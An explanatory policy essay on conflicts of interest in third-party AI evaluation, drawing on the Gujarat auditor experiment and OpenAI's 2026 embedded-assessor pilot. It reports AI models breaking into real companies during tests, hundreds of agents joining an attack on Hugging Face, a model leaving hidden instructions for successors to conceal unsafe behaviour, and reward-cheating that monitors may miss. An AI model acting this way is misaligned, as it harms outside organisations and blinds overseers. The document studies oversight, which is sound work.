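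Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and that it runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and each developer's model went through 5,000 runs, a single developer would have a 39% chance of at least one incident, and four developers together would have an 86% chance. A supplier with many clients should therefore expect to see even rare failures.

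Attacks on real organisations are difficult to find after the tests have run. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, six of which contained such an attack. Someone who read a random 1% of the transcripts, about 1,400, would have had only a 6% chance of finding any of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. The open internet connection was presumably there in every run of the affected tests, so trying to load a web page from a test machine beforehand would probably have revealed it.

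One advantage of sharing a supplier was that once Anthropic had found the fault, Irregular could fix it for everyone and warn the other clients within days. If each developer had used a different firm, the others might have learned of the danger only from Anthropic's public report, and might not have realised that their own tests had the same fault.

The public didn't get such a prompt warning. On 7 August Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, but Google felt that this did not require public disclosure and confirmed it only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it (The Irish Times, 2026, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*). Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant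 labs in late July, so it presumably knew about Google's incidents when it declined to answer.

Irregular may have been protecting a client's confidence, and Google says it informed the three companies. But Irregular, which tests models for danger, was waiting for its clients to decide when the public could hear about a danger in its own tests.

### What Irregular and its clients changed

Irregular switched off the affected test and reviewed its logs. It plans to document the setup of each test with the client, check fictional names again before every run, have people read more of the transcripts, and publish a white paper on running such tests safely. Woodward complained to The Record that in its post Irregular gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the changes, and offered outside readers no way to verify them.

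Anthropic has set requirements that partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it. Before METR had reached any conclusions, Anthropic found its fourth incident, from January 2026, because collecting transcripts for METR led it to notice a set that its first search had missed.

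Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped working with Irregular. They had few alternatives, and a firm that has just been through this may be more careful than one that hasn't. Stricter requirements should make a repeat less likely, but they also raise the fixed cost of becoming an evaluator. If small new firms can't afford to meet them, developers will depend even more on the few firms that can.

### OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath

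Epoch AI's paper on its FrontierMath benchmark was late to acknowledge OpenAI's support, a problem that Epoch's clients could not have discovered by inspecting its computers. Epoch introduced the benchmark in November 2024, with hundreds of original problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. The best models then solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch kept most of the problems private so that developers couldn't train models on the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The paper acknowledged OpenAI's support only after that announcement.

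The following month, a contractor for Epoch wrote anonymously on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, conceded that the organisation had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, and it had not named the lab. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, which it had agreed only verbally not to use for training.

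Contributors cared about this access as well as the money. Six of them told Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, that they had not known OpenAI would have access that its competitors lacked. Most of the six were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

A developer can benefit from seeing a test even if it keeps a promise not to train on it. Suppose it tries ten versions of a model on the problems. It can release the one that does best, or notice that all ten are weak in geometry and buy more geometry training data. A competitor that has never seen the problems can't do either. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this with FrontierMath, but readers had no reason to ask while the arrangement was secret.

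Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them from OpenAI. It also promised to tell future contributors from the start who was funding a project and who could use the results.

The 50 reserved problems allow a useful but limited check. If o3 had solved 25% of the other 250 and almost none of the reserved ones, readers would have had good reason for suspicion. But with so few reserved problems, a model equally good at both sets could easily score up to about 13 percentage points higher on one set by chance, so an unfair advantage smaller than that could go unnoticed.

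Epoch could also run its own tests. In April 2025 it found that the public version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems, which gave customers a better idea of what they were getting. The result doesn't show that OpenAI's earlier claim was false, because OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

### Which remedy fits which weakness

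Disclosure would have solved much of Epoch's problem at almost no cost. Mathematicians could have decided whether to contribute knowing who the funder was, and readers could have considered OpenAI's access when judging its score. An evaluator can ensure disclosure by refusing any contract that hides its funder. But disclosing the funder would not have helped Irregular's clients, who knew whom they had hired and needed someone to check Irregular's work.

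Scale's customers learned about Meta's stake when everyone else did, and they were free to leave. Leaving protected them, but it also broke up the cost-sharing arrangement. Contracts could require an evaluator to warn its clients before selling shares to a developer, and to return or delete the confidential material of any client that then leaves. A nonprofit evaluator has no shares to sell, although a developer can still hire its director.

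A second evaluator would help with both a common error and a change of ownership. In the earlier example of eight labs, a second standing team added $250,000 to each lab's yearly bill. The labs could then switch teams if a competitor bought a stake in one, and they would be more likely to notice either team's mistakes, provided that each team built its own test environment. But if one developer secretly paid for both teams, readers might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

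## The Gujarat experiment on auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit

None of the AI cases so far proves that an evaluator softened a report to please the developer who paid for it. To prove that, someone would have to compare the report with what the same evaluator would have written if a different body had hired it. Economists have made this comparison with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditors at some factories, kept the old system at others, and had a second team measure pollution at both.

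### How factories bought clean reports

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private firm to do the audit. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent their report to the factory and the state regulator.

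The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify any who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator also punished polluters, cutting off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories in the year before the study.

Taking all the required measurements at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about $800. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as $200, so many auditors must have been skipping some of the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them.

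### The experiment

The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform applied to the audits of 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
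- Engineering colleges that never audited these factories themselves repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew about these back-checks but not when or where they would happen. Half took place within ten days of the audit visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

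Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings under both systems.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| According to the back-checks | about 56% | about 62% |
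| Falsely reported as within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |

The reform therefore eliminated about four fifths of the false reports. Under the old system, auditors often falsely reported readings just below the pollution limit. Boiler smoke may contain up to 150 milligrams of fine particles per cubic metre, and 73% of their readings for these particles were between 75% and 100% of that limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. A reading in that range keeps the factory out of trouble without looking suspiciously low. Some factories were actually much cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that auditors were also skipping measurements to save effort.

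The same audit firms reported differently under the reform, so its effect did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors. Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the reform.

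Pollution was also lower at the reformed factories, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in waste water, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense given how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

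The emissions result is less certain than the one for honesty because it depends partly on a few factories under the old system with extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate by a third to a half, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They also tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300.

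In 2015 the regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that the regulator acted on the recommendation to pay auditors a predetermined fee.

### When softening a report pays

Suppose an auditor discovers that a client is breaking the rules. Let *p* be the chance that the client drops her if she reports it, and *V* the value of the future work she would lose. Let *q* be the chance that someone catches her if she softens the report, and *F* the penalty she would then face. Softening pays when

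*p* × *V* > *q* × *F*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest report gives her a 50% chance of losing $200,000 in future work, an expected loss of $100,000. A softened report gives her a 5% chance of a $500,000 penalty, an expected loss of $25,000. On average, she is $75,000 better off if she softens the report.

Random assignment reduces *p* to zero, because the client can no longer drop her. Softening the report would then cost her $25,000 on average and gain her nothing. The client could still offer her a bribe, but it would have to exceed $25,000 to make softening worthwhile. If back-checks raised *q* from 5% to 20%, the bribe would have to exceed $100,000.

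Without random assignment, back-checks would have to be very good at catching dishonesty. If they had a 20% chance of catching her, the expected penalty would only equal the $100,000 she stands to lose by being honest, so she would have no financial reason to prefer honesty. A central pool without random assignment prevents the client from withholding this year's fee, but the client can still choose someone more lenient next year.

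The inequality assumes that softening a report is a calculated choice. Some psychologists and economists argue that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. In Gujarat, however, the same audit firms reported more honestly once their incentives changed, so much of the false reporting there must have been within their control.

### Which part of the reform worked

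Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. They had too few factories to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own, for the reasons given above.

The evidence about the bonus for accuracy, which began a year later, is somewhat better. Pollution readings at the reformed factories had been falling through the first year, probably because the factories were getting cleaner. When the bonus began, those readings jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, while readings at factories under the old system did not. But nobody randomised the timing of the bonus, so another change between the two years might have caused part of the jump.

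Back-checks alone may also have improved reporting. When the colleges began visiting factories under the old system, auditors whose clients had just had a visit started reporting more accurately on those factories, even though they received no new fee or bonus for that work. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The higher fee probably did little by itself. Taking real readings instead of inventing them would have cost an auditor about $520 more per audit, but the new fee was only about $420 higher than the old average. Without a risk of getting caught, auditors would have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings.

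*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) correctly describes the study as showing that audits were more accurate when a common pool paid for them instead of the audited firm. But the auditors also faced random assignment and back-checks, so an AI policy that copied only the pool might achieve much less.

### How AI testing differs from measuring smoke

The Gujarat auditors had to report a number that the law limited, but red-teaming rarely has either a number to report or a legal limit. A red-teamer who wants to please a developer can call a flaw "moderate" instead of "serious", and no second measurement will prove her wrong. Brundage and colleagues note that AI companies' safety frameworks often set very high levels for unacceptable risk, and that claims about how well safeguards work are often vague. A back-check could work for a narrower claim, such as that a filter blocks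 95% of a certain type of request.

Effort is also harder to judge in red-teaming than in pollution auditing, where an invented smoke reading will usually differ from a real one. A red-team report with no findings could mean that the testers were lazy or unlucky, or that the model was sound. If a second team then found a flaw, the first team could truthfully say that diligent testers miss things too.

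One way around this, suggested in theoretical work by Rahman (2012) that Duflo and colleagues cite, is to secretly change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. With AI, this could mean planting ten flaws in a test version of a model. A diligent tester with a 30% chance of finding each flaw would miss all ten less than 3% of the time, so a tester who reports none probably didn't look very hard. The drawback is that the developer would usually have to plant the flaws and could tell a friendly evaluator where they are.

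Random assignment needs enough qualified candidates. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety testing of frontier AI, with perhaps 15 to 20 of them at Apollo Research. For a specialised subject such as biological weapons, there might be only two or three candidates to draw from. The back-checkers would then have to come from the same small group, whose members know each other and may hope to work together.

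A newly assigned evaluator would also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in complicated fields might have to last more than a year. But Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which monitors were more lenient at places they had inspected before.

Back-checks are even harder when a model is secret, because a second evaluator would need access to the same unreleased model under the same conditions. But unlike smoke from a factory, a model can be stored, and the developer can run exactly the same version a month later.

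Perhaps the largest difference is that outside testing of AI has mostly been voluntary. Random assignment stops a client from dropping an auditor only if the client has to accept one. A developer assigned a strict evaluator could choose to go without. Even in Gujarat, where the law required audits, about 30% of the factories in the study didn't submit one in a given year, some because they had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them.

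The Gujarat regulator also acted on what it learned. Factories had a reason to clean up because the regulator could cut off their electricity after a bad pollution reading. An honest report on an AI model will have less effect if none of its readers can impose a penalty.

### Reputation, donations and the credit-rating agencies

Reputation might keep AI evaluators honest without any of these reforms. If an evaluator vouches for a model and is then proved badly wrong, people may not believe its next report. In related work, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. They also think reputation should matter more in a market with few auditors, as in AI. But they add that recent American experience shows reporting can be unreliable even in a very concentrated market.

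Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes how, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans together and paid agencies to rate them. If an analyst refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government certification and reputations to protect, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later, while refusing a client lost them business immediately.

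Some evidence for this goes beyond the anecdotes. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia (2011), which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. The inequality predicts this pattern when *V* goes up, though the study wasn't an experiment.

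*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) draws the same parallel for AI. One of its examples is that Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before releasing Llama 4. A bank shopped for the most generous agency, but a developer that can submit many versions and publicise the best result can get a flattering score from a single evaluator, even an honest one.

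The second possible restraint is money from donors. Like METR, AVERI, the auditing organisation where Brundage works, takes no cash from frontier developers. It also refuses cash from their executives. But MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI accepts free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Donations reduce *V*, but not to zero, because an evaluator still needs access to the next model. The penalty *F* may be small too, since an AI evaluator usually has no licence to lose. If both sides of the inequality are small, even a mild wish to stay on good terms with a developer could change which side is larger.

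### Who has proposed these remedies for AI

Raji and colleagues compared ten third-party auditing systems, mostly American, covering fields from organic food to nursing homes. In six, the audited company chooses and pays a private auditor, who must have some form of accreditation. In the other four, a public agency does the inspections. None of the ten used the arrangement the Gujarat researchers tested, in which someone other than the client selects and pays a private auditor.

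They recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They also want an oversight board that could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. HireVue, which makes hiring software, is one of their examples of what goes wrong. It commissioned an audit of its own product, controlled the scope, handled the publicity and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the results.

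An article in Tech Policy Press proposes an AI Assessment Fund, to which companies might contribute 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI. A company investing between $19 billion and $100 billion would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, which the article compares to the audit fees of large listed companies.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests giving early access to a group of auditors whom the developer has not chosen and who have different interests. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) considers having a public body appoint private auditors, and raises several objections. Appointment adds bureaucracy, which could cause delays and limit the supply of audits. Private auditors may get less access than a government agency would and may need security clearances. They could also still have a conflict of interest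 if the company they audit buys other services from them.

Delay is a serious objection when developers release models every few months. A public body could reduce the delay by drawing evaluators before it knows which model will need testing, much as courts keep lists of potential jurors, but this wouldn't increase the number of experts.

Other proposals would have governments license private verifiers but let developers choose among them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress that a commentary in Fortune (2026) supports, would create such verifiers. Scholl objects that licensing did not stop the rating agencies from competing to please their clients. He also doubts that the penalties would be large enough, noting that an accountant of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, was fined just $745,000. If that fine replaced the $500,000 penalty in the example above,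 the expected cost of softening would rise from $25,000 to about $37,000, still far below the $100,000 cost of honesty.

Brundage and colleagues would add an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. This would raise both *q* and *F*. They also list other sources of payment, including insurers, business customers in high-stakes sectors and levies on the industry. But they recommend none of these yet, because they find so little evidence on how they work, and they ask for more research.

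The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, first published by AI Frontiers, makes the case for insurers. An insurer that will have to pay for an accident wants to know how likely it is, so it has a reason to hire a strict evaluator. The article's model is UL, the American product-testing organisation, which began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers worried about electricity. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. The article argues that this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt, so they care whether it is safe. With AI, the victims may be people who never bought anything from the developer.

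Insurance would remove the developer's control over the auditor only if the insurer hired the auditor and the developer could not easily switch to a more lenient insurer. Insurers would also have to cover AI risks, because an insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to pay anyone to measure it. Insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests.

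## OpenAI's embedded assessors of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would examine how well it controls its models. They would work as embedded assessors, which means spending a period in the developer's offices and using its internal systems. OpenAI chose its assessors itself, whereas the factories in the Gujarat experiment had to accept whichever auditor the researchers drew for them. OpenAI also negotiated different terms with each organisation, so what each can find and publish depends on its own agreement.

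Two of the four, METR and Apollo Research, had tested OpenAI's models before. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model while it works.

### Six days with the records of an attack

OpenAI had already let outsiders in that summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the attack. They were first on site for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it didn't risk losing a fee if its report was harsh.

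The three investigators had far more material than they could read. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. If the investigators had divided the items among themselves and done nothing but read for six eight-hour days, they would have had about seven seconds for each.

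They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother Jones fairly concludes that the study was incomplete, but the investigators themselves pointed out its weaknesses. With more time on site, they could have checked more of the agents' work by hand.

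### A promise in September and dismissals in October

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would admit independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same day to match the pledge, using the phrase "employee-like access". Nobody defined either phrase, although an accountant and a safety researcher at the same company can see very different things.

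Even so, most employees can do some things that a visitor can't. They can ask a question of a colleague they have never met, or look through old discussions because something seems odd, without first explaining what they expect to find. This freedom matters most for problems that nobody has thought to include in an evaluator's brief.

By 12 October OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reports that the three later said they were worried OpenAI was retreating from its promise. The story doesn't include either side's account of why OpenAI dismissed them.

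*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the dismissals as evidence that the companies can't be trusted to do so. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he has seen more such cases than most people, though perhaps mainly the bad ones. If OpenAI punished the three for being open with outsiders, it has undermined its own programme, but the dismissals are much weaker evidence if it had unrelated reasons.

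But they could affect the assessors' work either way. An employee who saw a colleague lose his job after dealing with outside evaluators may be careful about what she tells the next ones, and she probably knows no more about the reason than the public does.

### What the four agreements contain

OpenAI's announcement says that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement. The individual terms come from that piece, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and press reports, including UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo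 researchers to assess AI safety*. A dash in the table marks a term that the press reports don't give.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; also, provisionally, a test of its monitors | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
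| Length | Four months, with six people | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Access | Code, data, training records and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; reasoning traces; selected tests; many transcripts | The inner workings of models; "deep access" |
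| Contact with staff | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | – | Researchers OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| Payment | – | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI provides computing, devices and desks | – |
| Approval of individual assessors | – | – | OpenAI reviews and approves each one | – |
| Redaction right | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
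| What it may publish | Two reports | Its findings, after redaction | One report, on released models only | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

METR seems to have the most freedom to choose its own questions. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at a task, and a model can learn to cheat to get the reward. METR will look for misbehaviour of this kind that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI limited the first phase to one training run. Within that run, METR will set its own priorities, draw samples and change its experiments as it learns more, but it can't investigate a suspicion in other runs.

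METR's second assessment would test OpenAI's monitors, the systems that watch models for suspicious behaviour. This could produce more reliable results than most red-teaming. If METR staged 100 forbidden actions and the monitors detected 80, a second team could repeat the test and compare the numbers, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did with the auditors' smoke readings.

Goodfire's task is more like consulting. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may be valuable, but someone who helps debug a training run isn't well placed to judge afterwards whether the run was sound.

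### What Apollo could prove

Apollo will look for "subversion", its term for a model's attempts to get around the controls on itself or its successors. OpenAI has already published one example. According to UA.News, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

Mowshowitz lists four claims that Apollo will test: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests and red-teaming don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The first three are denials, so a single counterexample would refute any of them, but as with any red-teaming, finding none wouldn't prove them.

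A random sample can at least put an upper limit on how often something happens. Suppose OpenAI's staff have used a model in a million sessions. Apollo reads 3,000 of them, chosen at random, recognises subversion whenever it occurs, and finds none. It can say with 95% confidence that subversion occurs in fewer than about one session in 1,000, so there could still have been almost 1,000 attempts in the full million.

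If OpenAI picked the 3,000 sessions, Apollo couldn't claim even that, because the other sessions might differ. So whether an assessor draws its own samples matters as much as how many records it gets. METR's agreement mentions sampling, while Transluce's provides for "select" evaluations and a large number of transcripts.

OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. According to UA.News, OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because they would make the company look bad. This promise is useful but will be hard for Apollo to check, because Apollo would need to see the withheld material to know the real reason.

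### Results that Transluce cannot publish

Transluce has disclosed its terms in unusual detail. It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce can request more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In the report, Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and explain how any refusals affected its conclusions.

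OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. As with the vetting of bounty participants, it could use this power to turn away an awkward critic. Transluce has promised to report refused access, but has not promised to report the rejection of people it proposes. Adding that promise would place little burden on either side.

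The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, which OpenAI uses but has not released. Transluce will examine at least one of them. If, for example, it found that OpenAI's tests catch 90% of the deceptive answers from a released model but only 40% of those from an internal one, the public report would include only the first figure. The report would be accurate, but readers would come away thinking that the tests work well.

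Transluce can say publicly that OpenAI's restrictions on non-public information affected its conclusions. This might warn readers that a result is missing, but it wouldn't tell them how bad it was. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, so at least someone above OpenAI's management will know what was left out.

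The restriction fits poorly with the programme's purpose. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, when outsiders have no other way to examine them. A competitor could learn something from a report on an unreleased model's abilities, but it would learn much less from a statement that OpenAI's deception tests miss more than half of the cases. A narrower rule could keep the model's abilities confidential and still let Transluce publish how well the tests work.

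The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 had a similar effect, because they made findings about unreleased versions confidential.

### What employees may tell Apollo

Apollo has a firmer right to publish unfavourable conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for removals because a conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its findings and the reader's ability to judge them. It calls this right to describe its own working conditions "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

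Information from employees falls under a stricter rule. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest and Apollo finds no logs, Apollo must leave the engineer's claim out of the report, but it may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

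There are good reasons for such a rule. The engineer may have misremembered or heard the story from someone else, and a published report would give it undeserved authority. The rule also encourages Apollo to look for records, which are better evidence. But when the only other evidence is beyond Apollo's agreed access, the rule lets OpenAI block a true statement by declining to confirm it.

OpenAI selects the people Apollo interviews, though Apollo can suggest others. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

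A short list can leave out everyone who knows about a problem, even if OpenAI compiles it in good faith. Suppose 100 people worked on a training run and five of them know about a flaw in it. If OpenAI approves ten of the 100 at random, the chance that the list includes at least one of the five is 42%. If it approves 30, the chance is 84%. A manager who approves the most experienced or most articulate people could do better or worse than random selection, depending on who noticed the flaw.

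An employee who has noticed something could still come forward, but under the rule about unapproved staff, she can't have a serious conversation with Apollo without first telling her employer that she wants to talk. Some people would do this anyway, but after the dismissals in October, others may decide that it isn't worth the risk.

### Conflicts of interest and appeals

OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols for embedded assessments. A conflict disclosure is a notice to the other parties of an interest that could bias someone's judgement, such as shares in a competitor or a close friend on the team under review. Embedding makes both protocols more important, because an assessor who shares an office with OpenAI's researchers for four months may get on well with them and start to think about working there.

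Such rules can protect the public as well as OpenAI only if they cover ties to OpenAI itself. A company screening visitors for conflicts of interest will naturally think first of spies and rivals, and it has less reason to worry about someone who admires it.

Past cooperation is harder to deal with than personal ties. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several studies, including one that stress-tested training methods meant to prevent scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims). That work gives Apollo knowledge that a newcomer would take months to acquire. But when Apollo examines whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion, it may have to judge methods it helped to examine before. If the new study found a weakness that the earlier one had missed, Apollo would have to criticise its own work too.

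Under its dispute procedure, Transluce takes disagreements over access, redactions and other conditions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also go directly to the committee, so an executive can't delay a complaint by not acting on it.

The committee, which Transluce calls independent, belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, points out that this board overlaps almost entirely with the board of the business it controls. Nine of the Foundation board's 11 members also sit on the company's board. One of the other two, Paul Christiano, has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026.

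Directors who serve on both boards have a duty to the nonprofit's mission and another to investors. These duties could conflict in a dispute over publishing an embarrassing finding shortly before a product launch. An appeal to the committee is still better than none, particularly because the committee will have the full report. The appeal would be more convincing if the directors without a seat on the company's board decided it.

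### Fewer freedoms than an employee has

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. She complained that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She valued conversations with staff because "they help you find your blind spots".

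Internal messages might be the best place to find doubts that never reached an official document. They also contain personal matters and many secrets unrelated to safety, so OpenAI has some reason not to give assessors access to all of them. It could let assessors search the channels of the teams they are studying, and have them report any searches it refuses.

Korbak was harsher, calling Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI picked credible partners, but he also believes it falls short of the promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge of 12 September.

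Mother Jones objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor and had the final say on much of what they would investigate. It discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The terms do differ, but this isn't necessarily a fault, since an assessor studying training runs needs different records from one studying tests. Different terms become a problem if OpenAI gives the most freedom to the assessors whose questions are least awkward for it.

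ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes OpenAI's decision to admit assessors partly to political pressure and reports that California sued the company the same week. The state's attorney general cited 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, as showing a "loss of control".

By early December, Apollo was also complaining. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo thought this was too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, and researchers at Nightingale doubted Apollo could reach a definite result.

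If that account is right, the restriction would weaken some of Apollo's four claims more than others. Apollo could still say whether one part of training rewarded subversion, but it could say little about whether training as a whole did, because a later stage can undo or reverse what an earlier one taught. The complaint also shows the value of the right to describe working conditions. Without that right, the public might have learned of the limits only from the final report, or never.

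### OpenAI's reply and the AEF-1 standard

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It said it expects to deepen its work with the assessors and to share what it learns, so that others can develop good practices. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

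The reply is partly fair, because companies have little experience of letting outsiders explore systems that hold some of their most valuable secrets, and a six-week pilot is a sensible way to learn. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they haven't settled the details.

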